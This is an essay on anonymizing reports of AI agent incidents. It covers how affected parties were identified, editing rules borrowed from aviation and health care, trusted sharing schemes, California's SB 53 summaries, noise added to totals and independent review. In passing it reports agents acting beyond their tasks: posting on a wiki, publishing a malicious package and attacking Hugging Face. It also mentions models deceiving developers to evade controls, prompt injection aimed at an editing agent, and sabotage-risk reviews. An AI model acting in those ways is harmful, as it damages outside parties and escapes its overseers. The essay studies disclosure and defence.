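An affected party's own records can settle questions that public traces leave open. Wikimedia could look for edits that readers had never seen and for requests that had not changed a page. It could also report what it had not found. Its search found no evidence that agents had used Wikipedia as a message board, which a newspaper that knew only about the German wiki might reasonably have guessed.

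Wikimedia has security staff and many volunteer editors, but it still expressed concern about how much effort the search took. It pointed out that many websites lack the money or people for such an investigation. A deployer is therefore more likely to stay unknown when its agents disturb only small websites.

Wikimedia wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. If the companies had done so, a moderator could have known on the first day whose agents were posting on DSEWiki. Deployers could then hardly expect to remain anonymous to the people their agents affected, although those people might still choose not to disclose the deployers' names.

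### How the routes compare

The table treats the malicious package separately from the security company, because the public learned about one and not the other.

| What was unknown | What became public | How | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police department in Anthropic's October report | Its name | A police statement and press coverage; the first source is unclear | About one day after the report |
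| Other government agencies in that report | Apparently nothing | | |
| Malicious package in Anthropic's July report | Its name and date | Public software records, an outsider and a journalist | 38 days to the outsider's post, though he may have known within about a week |
| Security company that ran the package | Apparently no name | | |
| The other two companies in the July report | Apparently no names | | |
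| Open-source project in AISI's report | Apparently no name | | |
| Deployer in the wiki incident | OpenAI | Public edits and company insiders | 103 days after the first posts on DSEWiki |

The quickest way for an affected party to become known was to identify itself publicly. This also carries the least risk of a wrong name, since the police, for example, could find the tip in their own records. But most affected parties had little to gain from doing so. A security company whose own scanner ran malware would have to explain that to its customers.

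Public traces reach more people and last longer, but what they reveal depends on where an agent leaves them. The posts on DSEWiki made the affected website obvious, but readers had to infer who had deployed the agent. The agent's proposal on GitHub would have led readers directly to the affected project. PyPI is a shared registry, so the package showed what the agent had published but not who had installed it.

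Journalists were rarely the first to discover these cases. Hakan tested an outsider's idea, and Reuters published on the same day as the researchers. Reuters also had sources inside OpenAI, which the researchers' data could not replace. Google's security test in May is an exception, because Google disclosed it only after a newspaper asked about it.

Third parties held a great deal of information, and the risk of identification depended on whether they published it. PyPI's statistics and the OSV database were public and helped to identify the package. GitHub, METR, the White House and the European Commission received information in confidence, and there is no sign that any of them leaked a name. This is encouraging for publishers who want to share full details with a few trusted readers, though the information had been kept confidential for only months.

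In the two searches by outsiders, one person used AI to find the package, and Von Arx and her colleagues used it to decide where to look. Neither example gives a success rate, but both show that the methods from the experiments on court rulings and interviews also work on agent incidents. The mistaken match by the two security firms shows that errors also occur with these incidents.

### The cases that nobody can count

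The reports by Anthropic and AISI left at least six affected parties unnamed: three companies, an open-source project, a police department and another government agency. The public has apparently learned the name of one. These cases are too few, and their circumstances too different, to show how often anonymity fails.

Collecting more cases from the news would not solve the problem, because a party whose identity comes out is more newsworthy than one that stays anonymous. Suppose publishers withhold the names of 100 parties and 20 are later identified. If a researcher hears about 90% of the identified parties but only 10% of the others, the list will contain 18 identified parties and 8 anonymous ones. The researcher would estimate that anonymization fails 69% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

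Other errors make the estimate too low. A rival, an investor or an attacker who works out a company's name may have good reason not to announce it, so a party that looks hidden may already be known to those it most wanted to avoid. The outsider who identified the PyPI package seems to have kept his document for about a month before mentioning it to the group. If he had never posted it, the package would still count as unidentified.

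Some incidents are not counted because nobody reports them. Anthropic found its three July incidents only by searching 141,006 test runs, and the two companies it had reached by the time it published had not noticed the intrusions. A deployer that does not search its logs produces no anonymized report to test for re-identification risk, and the affected party may not know that an incident occurred.

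These incidents also do not directly test whether readers could name a deployer described by its sector and size, as in the report on the invented insurer. Anthropic and AISI identified themselves as deployers, and OpenAI had published nothing about the wiki.

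## Editing a report so that it still teaches

A publisher can choose what its own report contains, though it can't stop a police department from making a statement or a software registry from keeping records. Aviation and health care authorities have edited safety reports for years, and their rules are a useful starting point for editing reports on agent incidents.

### How NASA edits pilots' reports

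NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff between 1976 and 2023. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that contains the reporter's name and address, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. Analysts select about 7% of reports for the public database, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

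NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) shows how analysts make the details they keep less specific. They record the date as a year and month, the time as one of four six-hour blocks, and each aircraft as a letter. They give the operator's type, such as "air carrier", instead of its name, and replace an airport's name with "ZZZ". A November 2025 record on a website of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the airport as "ZZZ" and the state only as "US".

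Analysts keep much more about the flight itself. The form has fields for the aircraft's make and model, the phase of flight, the weather, human factors such as fatigue, who or what noticed the problem, and how it ended. The November record describes a home-built aircraft landing in daylight and good visibility during a training flight. Other pilots can use these facts without knowing the airport or the day. According to NASA's search instructions, each record also includes the reporter's account, with identifying details removed, and an analyst's summary of one or two sentences.

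Until 1995, the database left out the aircraft's make and model, according to the FAA, so anyone studying problems with one type of aircraft would have struggled to find the relevant reports. Removing the name of the AI model from every agent incident report would cause the same difficulty.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular for pilots and other staff, states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. This shows that NASA has kept the names to itself, but colleagues may still have recognized a reporter from the published account. The system also mainly hides individuals, which is easier than hiding an organization because a pilot has far more peers than a large health insurer does.

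Publishers of agent incident reports should keep the complete original records, because a publisher that explains why an agent failed may later have to prove that explanation. NASA destroys its originals, and it warns users of its data that they can do little to verify a report once the identifying details are gone. NASA can accept this limit because it collects warnings of possible hazards and investigates few of them.

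### Rules for hospitals and European aviation

The US regulation 42 CFR 3.212, issued under the 2005 patient-safety law, gives two ways to establish that a safety report no longer identifies a health care provider, such as a hospital. The text is on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

The simpler route is to remove everything on a list:

- thirteen direct identifiers, including names, phone numbers, web addresses and IP addresses
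- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if that area has more than 20,000 people
- every part of the incident's date except the year
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The list also covers identifiers of the provider's parent company, subsidiaries and staff. Removing everything on the list is not enough if the publisher actually knows that the intended recipient could identify the provider by combining the text with other reasonably available information.

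That last condition is important because the list alone can fail to prevent identification. An area with 20,000 people may have only one hospital. The list also doesn't mention size, so "a health insurer in Ohio with over 5,000 employees" might pass even if Ohio had only one. A publisher that had counted the candidates could not use that text, but one that never counted could publish it without breaking the rule, because the condition covers only what the publisher knows.

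The other route is a statistical judgment by a qualified expert, who must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the methods and results. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "very small." A publisher using this route might be able to keep a month or a city if many providers fit the description, but might have to cut more than the list requires if few do.

Text that meets the standard is no longer privileged or confidential once the provider releases it, so a patient who later worked out which hospital it described could try to use it in court.

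The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) governs reports of aviation incidents and distinguishes two levels of editing. "Disidentified" information omits personal data, such as names and addresses, but can still name an airline. "Anonymisation" also removes the organization's name and any other detail that could let a reader infer who the reporter or a third party was. National databases may not contain personal details. Each country must publish a yearly review with anonymized totals and may publish anonymized reports of single events.

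An agent incident report that omits the engineers' names but includes the insurer's would be disidentified, not anonymized. The publisher should tell the insurer whether it is promising disidentification or anonymization.

### Six edits, from cheapest to most costly

The publisher should start by removing the details that teach readers least, which in the insurer's report are the exact count, the calendar dates and the number of employees. Other deployers hardly need these details, but without them the editor of an incident database may no longer be able to tell whether two reports describe the same event, and could count it twice.

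Next, the publisher can generalize the dates, places and counts that readers do need. "The first quarter" still shows roughly how recent the incident is, and "4% of claims" shows how serious it was. According to NASA's *Confidentiality*, the agency's similar scheme for railroads generalizes or removes dates, times and related information from which someone could infer an identity. With generalized dates, however, readers can no longer check whether the incident came before or after some other event, such as a new release of Model M. Sometimes the publisher can replace a detail with the reason it mattered. If the errors went unnoticed because no reviewers work on weekends, "over a weekend" is more useful than the date and fits many more days.

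Generalization works only if the publisher uses the same broad terms everywhere. If the report says "the first quarter" and a manager later mentions in a talk that the incident happened in the spring, listeners can work out that it was March.

A publisher can also split an event into lessons and publish each one separately. Suppose half of the 40 large insurers assumed earlier have an agent that reads codes from a coverage tool, and a quarter let an agent deny claims without review. A lesson about misread codes fits 20 insurers, and a lesson about missing reviews fits ten. If the two features are unrelated, a report containing both lessons fits only about five.

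Splitting the incident into separate lessons hides how the failures combined. The code change did so much damage because nobody was reviewing the denials, and neither lesson would show this. When the National Academies reviewed NASA's redacted survey of airline pilots, they praised it for still letting analysts link all of one anonymous pilot's numerical answers. Splitting removes that kind of link. It can also make one incident look like two, and it protects the company only if the lessons don't share an invented name or distinctive phrase that would let readers match them.

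NASA combines several reports of the same event into one record, which also makes it harder to tell who contributed which detail. An incident publisher can also combine similar events at different companies, for example by writing that agents at three insurers misread a code after a supplier changed it. This removes details found at only one insurer, but the account should keep those that readers would want, such as that one insurer caught the error within an hour because it counted denials. The publisher should combine events from at least three companies, because with only two, each could work out the other's part. It should also avoid blending the details into a single story, because readers would assume that all the failures happened at one company.

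Delaying publication gives a supplier time to repair a faulty tool before attackers read about it, and by then fewer people remember the complaints. But a delay doesn't erase outside records, and a lawsuit may add new ones in the meantime. Delay is also the edit most likely to let the same failure happen elsewhere. ASRS limits this danger by sending urgent warnings separately. NASA removes the identifying details and promptly passes the warning to whoever can act on it, and it had sent 7,436 such messages by the end of 2023. One message that year named Los Angeles airport because the airport had to repaint confusing taxiway markings, but the pilots could remain anonymous. Similarly, the tool's supplier could immediately warn its customers about the new code without mentioning that an insurer had denied claims because of it, and the full account could follow months later.

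A long delay can also make readers trust the publisher less. Universe Today's *Controversial NASA Aviation Report Released* describes how Congress and news organizations criticized NASA for holding back the results of its pilot survey. NASA said it was protecting pilots' confidentiality and commercial information, but earlier reports had suggested that it was worried about airline profits. A publisher that waits should explain why in the report, but should not give the exact length of the delay, because readers could use that to calculate the date.

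Finally, the publisher can rewrite quotations so that nobody can identify the speaker or find a quoted letter by searching for the exact words. Readers then have to trust the publisher's reading of what someone said. A manager's "we assumed someone was checking" is better evidence of confusion than the paraphrase "responsibilities were unclear". Paraphrasing a prompt is riskier, because a small change in wording can change how an agent behaves. Before publishing a paraphrased prompt, the deployer can run the agent on it to check that the failure still occurs. Paraphrasing is also a poor way to hide which model wrote a passage, as the classifier test showed.

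### Why changing facts is different

These edits can leave a report vague or incomplete, but they need not make it false. Replacing a true detail with an invented one does make it false, even if it hides the company better. For example, the disguise in Verizon's account of the water utility seems to have hidden the utility, but nobody can use the number of stolen records.

A false detail can cause harm if it affects what readers do. Suppose the publisher moves the insurer's incident to a bank. Other banks might check their loan agents for a fault in a tool that only health insurers use, while insurers would ignore the report. The European Union insists on accurate data in its aviation regulation for a similar reason: inaccurate reports can lead people to work on the wrong problem and reduce confidence in the whole reporting scheme.

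An obvious placeholder such as "Insurer A" misleads nobody. If a publisher decides it must change anything else, it should tell readers so and state which parts they can rely on. For example, it could say that the tool, the order of events and the failed safeguards are accurate, but some details about the company are not. The publisher should never alter a detail that helps explain the failure. It should also give the true version to anyone who compiles statistics, or ask them to leave the report out.

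### Categories instead of a story

A more drastic edit replaces the narrative with coarse categories, as Pustozerova and colleagues recommend. Each category should be broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports but narrow enough to show important differences between incidents. A rare combination of categories may identify a company, and it may also disappear from the published figures if the publisher withholds small groups or adds random noise.

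Five fields with four options each allow 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Coding the 487 public records in the Agent Incident Registry this way would give about one record for every two combinations. Three fields would give 64 combinations, with an average of nearly eight records in each, but three fields can't describe an agent in much detail. In practice, incidents wouldn't be spread evenly. Common failures would fill a few combinations, while rare ones would each be the only record in theirs. A combination with one report could still fit hundreds of companies, so the publisher has to count companies as well as reports.

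A serious objection to using categories alone is that people learn about agent failures from the sequence of events, which a report made up only of categories would leave out. Pustozerova and colleagues themselves argue that an agent incident should be described as a path leading to the failure. They are discussing what investigators should record, so this doesn't contradict their advice on privacy.

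Suppose a report reduces the insurer's incident to three labels: "tool output misread; no human review; outsiders noticed". The same labels would fit an insurer whose tool never changed but whose new model misread the old codes. The first insurer needed a check on the tool's output, while the second needed to test the new model before using it. Readers would learn even less from a few labels than from the blacked-out records in Zhu and Pu's experiment.

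A better compromise is to describe the company with categories and the agent's actions with a short narrative. Categories are enough for most of the details that identify a deployer, such as its size and location. The sequence of the agent's actions needs a narrative, but a general account of it usually fits many companies. ASRS records combine coded fields and narratives in this way, and the FAA calls the narratives a "rich source of information" about hazards and human factors.

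### Transcripts and logs

In a transcript, a single technical string can identify a company even after the publisher has edited everything else. The examples below are invented.

| In the log | What it could reveal | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname: claims-db2.midwest | The region, and a naming style that former staff recognize | [claims database] |
| Name of a software package | A public registry entry with an exact date, or an internal project | [package A], with a note on what it does |
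| Timestamp: 3 March, 14:07:52, UTC−6 | The date and the time zone | 0 seconds, with later steps timed from there |
| Error message in full | The product and its version | "The tool did not recognize the policy number" |
| Unusual phrase in a letter | A copy of the letter that a patient posted online | A paraphrase |

Before release, the publisher should search both the draft and the web for each of these strings. The draft search shows whether any copies remain, including abbreviations and encoded forms, which are easy to miss in a long log. The web search shows what an outsider would find, but it also sends the string to the search company. If a private hostname adds nothing to the lesson, it is therefore safer to delete it without looking it up.

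Each placeholder should stand for the same thing throughout a transcript, like the letters that NASA gives to aircraft. If every machine becomes "[redacted]", readers can't tell whether the agent returned to the first database or moved to another one. The publisher should assign new placeholders in the next transcript, so that nobody can use them to connect the two transcripts.

Replacing each name with a hash, a code that a program calculates from the name, gives little protection. Anyone with a list of likely names can run the same program on each one and look for a match. The US patient-safety rule allows a provider to label its records with codes only if the codes are not derived from information about the provider, which permits random labels but not hashes.

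Relative times can also help re-identify an incident. A clinic whose computer received several denials could compare the gaps between them with the gaps in the transcript. Rounding times to the nearest minute makes such a match less certain, but it can hide a fault that depends on timing, such as two tools updating the same record within a second.

Replacing raw events with their meaning can both help readers and protect the company. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a click on a region of a web page, which is hard to interpret until someone translates it as a click on the "approve" button. The translation also removes the screen position, which might reveal whose software it was.

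A long transcript may contain thousands of such strings, so publishers will want an AI tool to help find them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could get an agent that files or analyzes reports to disclose information or hide it in the text. The danger is greatest when the incident was an attack, because the editing agent will read a transcript that may still contain the instructions that misled the first agent. The publisher should remove those instructions or mark them as untrusted before using the tool. Afterwards, the publisher should run an ordinary text search of the result for every name it meant to remove, and a person should read the passages that will be published.

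### The insurer's report, edited twice

A light edit of the invented report removes the dates, the number of employees and the exact count, and adds an explanation of the failure:

> In the first quarter, an agent at a US health insurer wrongly denied about 4% of the claims it handled over three days. The agent, which ran on Model M, used a tool to check whether a policy covered a treatment. After an update, the tool returned "C" instead of "1" for covered treatments. The agent took "C" to mean "closed" and denied the claims. The software did not check the format of the tool's answers, nobody reviewed the denials, and the monitor counted crashes but not denials. The insurer learned of the errors when clinics complained.

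A heavy edit also hides the sector, the model, the date and the scale of the harm:

> An organization let an agent decide routine requests. A supplier changed a code in one of the agent's tools, and the agent began to read "yes" as "no". The software did not check the format of the tool's answers, nobody reviewed the refusals, and the monitor did not count them. People outside the organization pointed out the errors.

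Both versions explain the failure better than the original did. The table shows what else each one tells another deployer.

| What another deployer wants to know | Light edit | Heavy edit |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent failed | Yes, with the exact codes | Yes, in general terms |
| Which safeguards were missing | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it uses the same tool | Perhaps, if it recognizes the codes | No |
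| Whether it uses the same model | Yes | No |
| How much harm followed | Yes | No |
| How recently it happened | To within three months | No |
| Whether the incident concerns its own sector | Yes | No |

The light version is still vulnerable to linkage. If the tool's supplier has published a note about the change from "1" to "C", a reader could identify the tool from it and then look for insurers that use that tool with Model M.

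The heavily edited version gives a stranger almost nothing to search for, though the insurer's staff may still recognize the incident. But other health insurers have no reason to read it closely, and nobody can use it to judge how much to spend on prevention. It also reads like general advice, so a skeptical manager might doubt that the incident happened.

If patients and the supplier have published nothing, the light version may be safe enough. If the supplier's note is public, the publisher can remove the two codes and the model's name from the light version and keep the rest. The publisher needs the heavy version only if the sector or the scale of the harm would lead readers to a news story or a court case.

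### Testing the draft before release

After editing, the publisher should ask people outside the case to try to name the organization. This test needs the organization's consent, because a tester who succeeds will know the name and even one who fails will know about an unpublished incident. Any other affected party that the report leaves unnamed should also have to consent to the test, and the testers should sign a confidentiality agreement.

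Following the patient-safety rule, testers should be allowed to use the information reasonably available to the people who will read the report. For a public report, that includes search engines, news archives, company registers and an AI agent with web access. Testers should not phone anyone or post questions online, since that could start the rumors the publisher wants to avoid. A journalist would make those calls, so the test will somewhat underestimate the risk.

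Half a day per tester is a reasonable time limit, since Sweeney's temporary worker needed about three hours per case. At least one tester should know the industry, because an outsider can't imitate a competitor who knows which insurers bought which tools.

Each tester should list the companies they suspect, with a probability for each and the details that pointed to it. Those details show the publisher what to edit next. The publisher should decide in advance what result it will accept, for example that no tester gives the real company a probability above 10%. If several testers confidently name the same wrong company, the draft also needs work, because readers may blame that company. The publisher should then test the new version on new people, since the first group has already seen the details that were removed.

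A tester may fail to identify the company in a draft report because they are bad at searching. To check this, the publisher can also give each tester an old anonymized report about a company that has since been named publicly, without saying which report is the old one. If a tester can't identify the company in either report, their failure on the draft is very weak evidence that it hides the company's identity.

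Several failures to name the company are weak evidence that it is hard to identify. If each tester had a 45% chance of naming it, all five testers in a group would fail about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five failures therefore show that the company isn't very easy to identify, but it could still be moderately easy. With 20 failures, the same calculation lowers the limit from 45% to about 14%. An agent can easily make 20 attempts, but attempts by the same model tend to miss the same clues, so 20 failures by an agent are weaker evidence than 20 failures by different people.

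The publisher should keep a record of the method and the results, as the patient-safety rule requires experts to do. It should also repeat the test before it republishes the report or adds a transcript. If testers can still name the insurer from the heavily edited version, further cuts would leave little to learn. The publisher would then have to ask the insurer for permission to name it, or share the useful version with fewer people.

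## Choosing who sees which version

If a publisher cannot hide the insurer's identity in a useful public report, it can still give different versions to different readers. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest basing the level of detail on whether a report is for the public, people trying to reproduce the incident, or a court. The table compares four routes.

| Route | What readers get | Who may identify the company | What can leak |
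|---|---|---|---|
| Named report, with consent | Everyone gets exact dates and products, and a company to question | Everyone, by design | Details about staff, suppliers and affected parties who did not consent |
| Anonymized public story | Everyone learns how the failure happened, usually in general terms | Insiders, and anyone who links the story to an outside record | The company's name, and with it everything in the story |
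| Detailed report for a restricted circle | Members get tool versions and logs, and the public gets nothing | Members who know the trade | The report itself, if a member passes it on |
| Public totals only | Everyone learns how many incidents there were, but not why | Companies that can subtract their own incidents | The fact that a particular company had an incident |

A publisher can combine routes, for example by posting the heavily edited version for everyone and sending the exact codes to other health insurers. It then has to test the two versions together, because every reader of the detailed version can also see the public one. The anonymized public story is still worth writing because a small insurer that belongs to no sharing scheme can find it with a search engine.

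### Naming the company with its consent

A report that names the insurer is the easiest to check. Patients can compare it with their denial letters, and other deployers can ask the insurer which tool was at fault.

But the insurer can consent only for itself. Once readers know its name, they may be able to work out who supplied the tool, which clinics complained and who ran claims automation. The publisher needs consent from these parties too, or must edit the details about them as carefully as before. Each party should agree to the final text, because an insurer that was happy to discuss a tool update may object to a sentence about the missing review.

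Consent also affects which incidents the public hears about. An insurer that caught the error within an hour has more reason to agree to be named than one that missed it for three days. If reports were published only when the company agreed to be named, readers would think companies supervise their agents better than they do.

### MITRE's circle of trusted companies

When other companies need the technical details, the publisher can use an existing sharing scheme. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, lets anyone submit an incident to its AI Incident Sharing initiative through a public website (MITRE, 2024). It then considers the submitter's organization for membership in a trusted community, whose members receive anonymized data about incidents at other organizations. The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks, so the insurer's wrongful denials would probably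 qualify.

*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) explains that defenders may need to know about the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE records this in STIX, a standard format that security software can read. Colter and colleagues promise "appropriately sanitized" data, but neither their paper nor MITRE's announcement lists what MITRE removes. Before submitting anything, the insurer should ask whether the other members will see its sector, size and suppliers.

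Sixteen organizations helped build the scheme, including the banks Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered, several security firms and a hospital operator. Some compete with each other, and rivals are the readers most likely to recognize an unnamed company. If the insurer's report reached ten other large insurers, their claims staff might identify the tool from its codes and remember who had bought it. For a restricted report, the publisher should therefore use the candidate count based on what people in the industry know.

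The report should still go to rivals, since an insurer that runs the same tool needs the warning most. The publisher can address it to the engineers who maintain agents, and have their companies agree not to try to identify the source or show the report to sales staff. Someone may still recognize the insurer behind the report, but that insurer would have a claim against a company that used the information to win its clients. Its lawyers will also want to know whether sharing its findings this way forfeits legal privilege.

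Because MITRE accepts reports from anyone, a report could come from an organization outside the circle, which enlarges the anonymity set. But submitting a report can also lead to membership, so if members can see who joins, a company that joins just after a new report appears may look like the report's source. MITRE could prevent this by admitting new members on fixed dates.

There is little public evidence of how much companies use the scheme. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) lists faster sharing of anonymized incidents among MITRE's plans for 2025, but neither it nor the 2024 announcements give the number of incidents submitted by companies. Members receive the data in confidence, so the scheme could be working well without outsiders knowing. Publishing a yearly count of submissions would help companies decide whether to join.

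MITRE also maintains a public collection of case studies called ATLAS. In one case, unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting a flaw in Ray, a program for running AI workloads. They stole data and used other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. Colter and colleagues' summary names the software but none of its users. Naming Ray is safe because so many organizations use it, but naming a tool with only three customers would not be.

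### Labels for passing a report on

People who receive a restricted report need to know who they can share it with. Security teams commonly indicate this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The table matches each label with a version of the insurer's report.

| Label | Who else may see it | Suitable version |
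|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individual recipients | The full transcript, shown to the tool's supplier in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues in the recipient's organization who need to know | Exact tool versions and settings |
| TLP:AMBER | Those colleagues, and clients who need to know | The faulty codes and how to check for them |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels | The light edit |
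| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The heavy edit |

The difference between the two AMBER labels matters when recipients include consultants and security firms. A security firm may have thousands of clients, and TLP:AMBER lets it pass the report to each one that needs it for protection. That is useful for a warning about a faulty tool but risky for a description of the company that had the incident.

TLP depends on trust. Recipients must ask the source before sharing a report more widely, but the protocol has no penalty for those who don't, and a court can order disclosure whatever the label. The labels also don't stop recipients from inferring whom a report describes. An engineer who recognizes the insurer from a transcript shared in a TLP:RED meeting can keep the transcript to herself and still tell others the insurer's name.

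### What California collects and publishes

Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, officials receive detailed reports and the public receives a yearly summary. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the office gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, makes a similar division between what officials and the public receive.

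Developers and members of the public can file these reports confidentially through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The reports are exempt from records requests, and the yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027, is anonymized. The California news outlet CalMatters points out that the public therefore won't learn which models were involved.

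The office or the attorney general can still send the full reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters notes that these copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. Each extra recipient adds to the risk that a name will leak.

#### How many developers the law covers

The reporting duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever their revenue. The law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue applies to other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, although CalMatters describes the law as targeting only companies that meet it.

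Few companies train models that large, probably between five and a dozen. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division almost certainly do. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and the leading French and Chinese developers may too, although California might struggle to enforce the duty abroad.

The number of reports will probably be small too, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers certain deaths and injuries, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The insurer's 1,840 denials would almost certainly not qualify, and the insurer would not have to report them anyway,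 because it did not build the model.

#### Subtracting from a small total

Suppose the first summary lists two incidents, and a developer knows that one is its own. It then knows that a rival had the other. If the law covers five developers, four candidates remain, each with a 25% chance if they are equally likely. One further detail, such as the type of harm, might narrow the four to one.

The public can also subtract announced incidents from a published total. If the total is three and two developers have each announced one, reporters know that one incident is unannounced and have only a few other developers to ask about it. If the total matches the number of announced incidents, readers can rule out every other developer.

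Subtraction is less reliable when developers are not the only ones who can report incidents. A developer that filed one report might see a total of two because one of its own engineers reported a second incident. The office could also count one incident twice if it didn't notice that two reports described it.

Public reporting also allows the planted reports that Pustozerova and colleagues warn about. A rival could file enough of them to push a total over the publication threshold, then subtract them from the published total. They call this a Sybil attack, the security term for one party posing as many. The rival would not have to be a developer to try this in California.

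The office's review is the main defense, because the summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed. An official can ask the developer about a suspicious report and discard it if it is false, in which case the rival would subtract the wrong number.

A broad band gives more protection than an exact total. If the office publishes "fewer than five incidents, possibly none", a developer that had one learns only that the others had at most three in total. Adding reports from New York, which has a similar law, would add little protection, since the same developers would report many of the same incidents there.

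### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn by subtraction. The office adds a random positive or negative number to the total, chosen so that any published result would be almost as likely if one of the incidents had not happened. For every possible result *t*,

P(*t*, with the incident) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*t*, without the incident)

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. The office chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

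Suppose a developer knows about every other incident in the total, including false ones it planted, and thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain rival also had one. The developer could work out from an exact total whether the rival did. If ε is 1, no published result can raise the developer's estimate above about 40%. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 22%.

This protection makes the total almost useless when there are only a few incidents. If the office added a standard kind of whole-number noise with ε set to 1, it would publish a true count of two correctly 46% of the time, be off by one 34% of the time, and be off by two or more 20% of the time. If ε were 0.1, the count would be off by at least five 64% of the time, so a legislator could not tell a quiet year from a bad one. The same noise would hardly affect a large total. It would change the Agent Incident Registry's count of 487 records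 by about ten on average, or 2%.

These figures hide a single incident, but a developer may have had several. To hide whether a developer had any incidents, when it could have had up to three, the office would have to add three times as much noise. With ε at 1, a count would then be correct only 17% of the time. Every additional published figure, such as a breakdown by month, requires more noise or weakens the protection.

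Noise also cannot disguise a written account or hide an incident that newspapers have covered. Differential privacy would suit a national count of thousands of agent incidents. For the handful of incidents in California, a band is simpler and does not put a false number in an official report. Legislators who need exact figures can ask for the full reports, which the law allows the office to send them.

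### Letting an independent reviewer see everything

Totals don't explain why an agent failed, and outsiders can't check a report that only a select group can read. An independent reviewer can partly solve both problems by examining the full records and publishing an edited account. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for working with METR, since some safety information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. It adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

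A company that has to share its records with an outsider has a strong reason to check that they are complete. The arrangement led Anthropic to discover the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents, which its original search had missed, while it was assembling transcripts for METR in August, before METR had published anything.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents, so the public has only Anthropic's own diagnosis. On 5 December 2026, METR's home page featured its work on the Hugging Face attack and on AI research at Anthropic, but no report on the incidents. The agreement's first eight weeks would have ended in early November if they began when Anthropic announced it, though Anthropic and METR could extend the period.

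#### What METR's other reports reveal about editing

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted versions of its report, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. An incident publisher could similarly ask a reviewer to compare the insurer's logs with the anonymized text and check that the edits had not changed the explanation.

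The company's right to edit the review itself has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it, but had made no redactions. Two weeks later, Anthropic used a similar right extensively. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and provide a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

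Such a table lets readers judge how far a conclusion depends on evidence they cannot see. It is harder to write for an anonymized incident, because describing what is missing can give readers a clue. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they hid. For example, the note "we removed the name of a registry for one rare disease" would undo the edit. A vaguer note, such as "we removed one detail of the workflow", avoids this problem.

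METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the editing rights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A review of several companies can also hide which one a finding concerns, though not very well if there are only a few. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. If such a report attributes a problem to "one participant", the public has four candidates, while each of the other three participants can rule itself out and has three. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

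METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies it assesses, and that this influenced its decisions. Each of the four companies could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

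#### Independence and access

Restricted access can limit a review as much as editing does. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient.

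Readers on the forum LessWrong criticized the terms of the investigation in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One objected that the investigators could cover only 7 to 13 July, could answer only seven agreed questions, and could not use the model responsible for most of the activity. Another argued that the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. A third still thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account. These views are compatible because a reviewer with limited access can confirm facts that the company would otherwise only assert, but can also miss anything outside the agreed questions.

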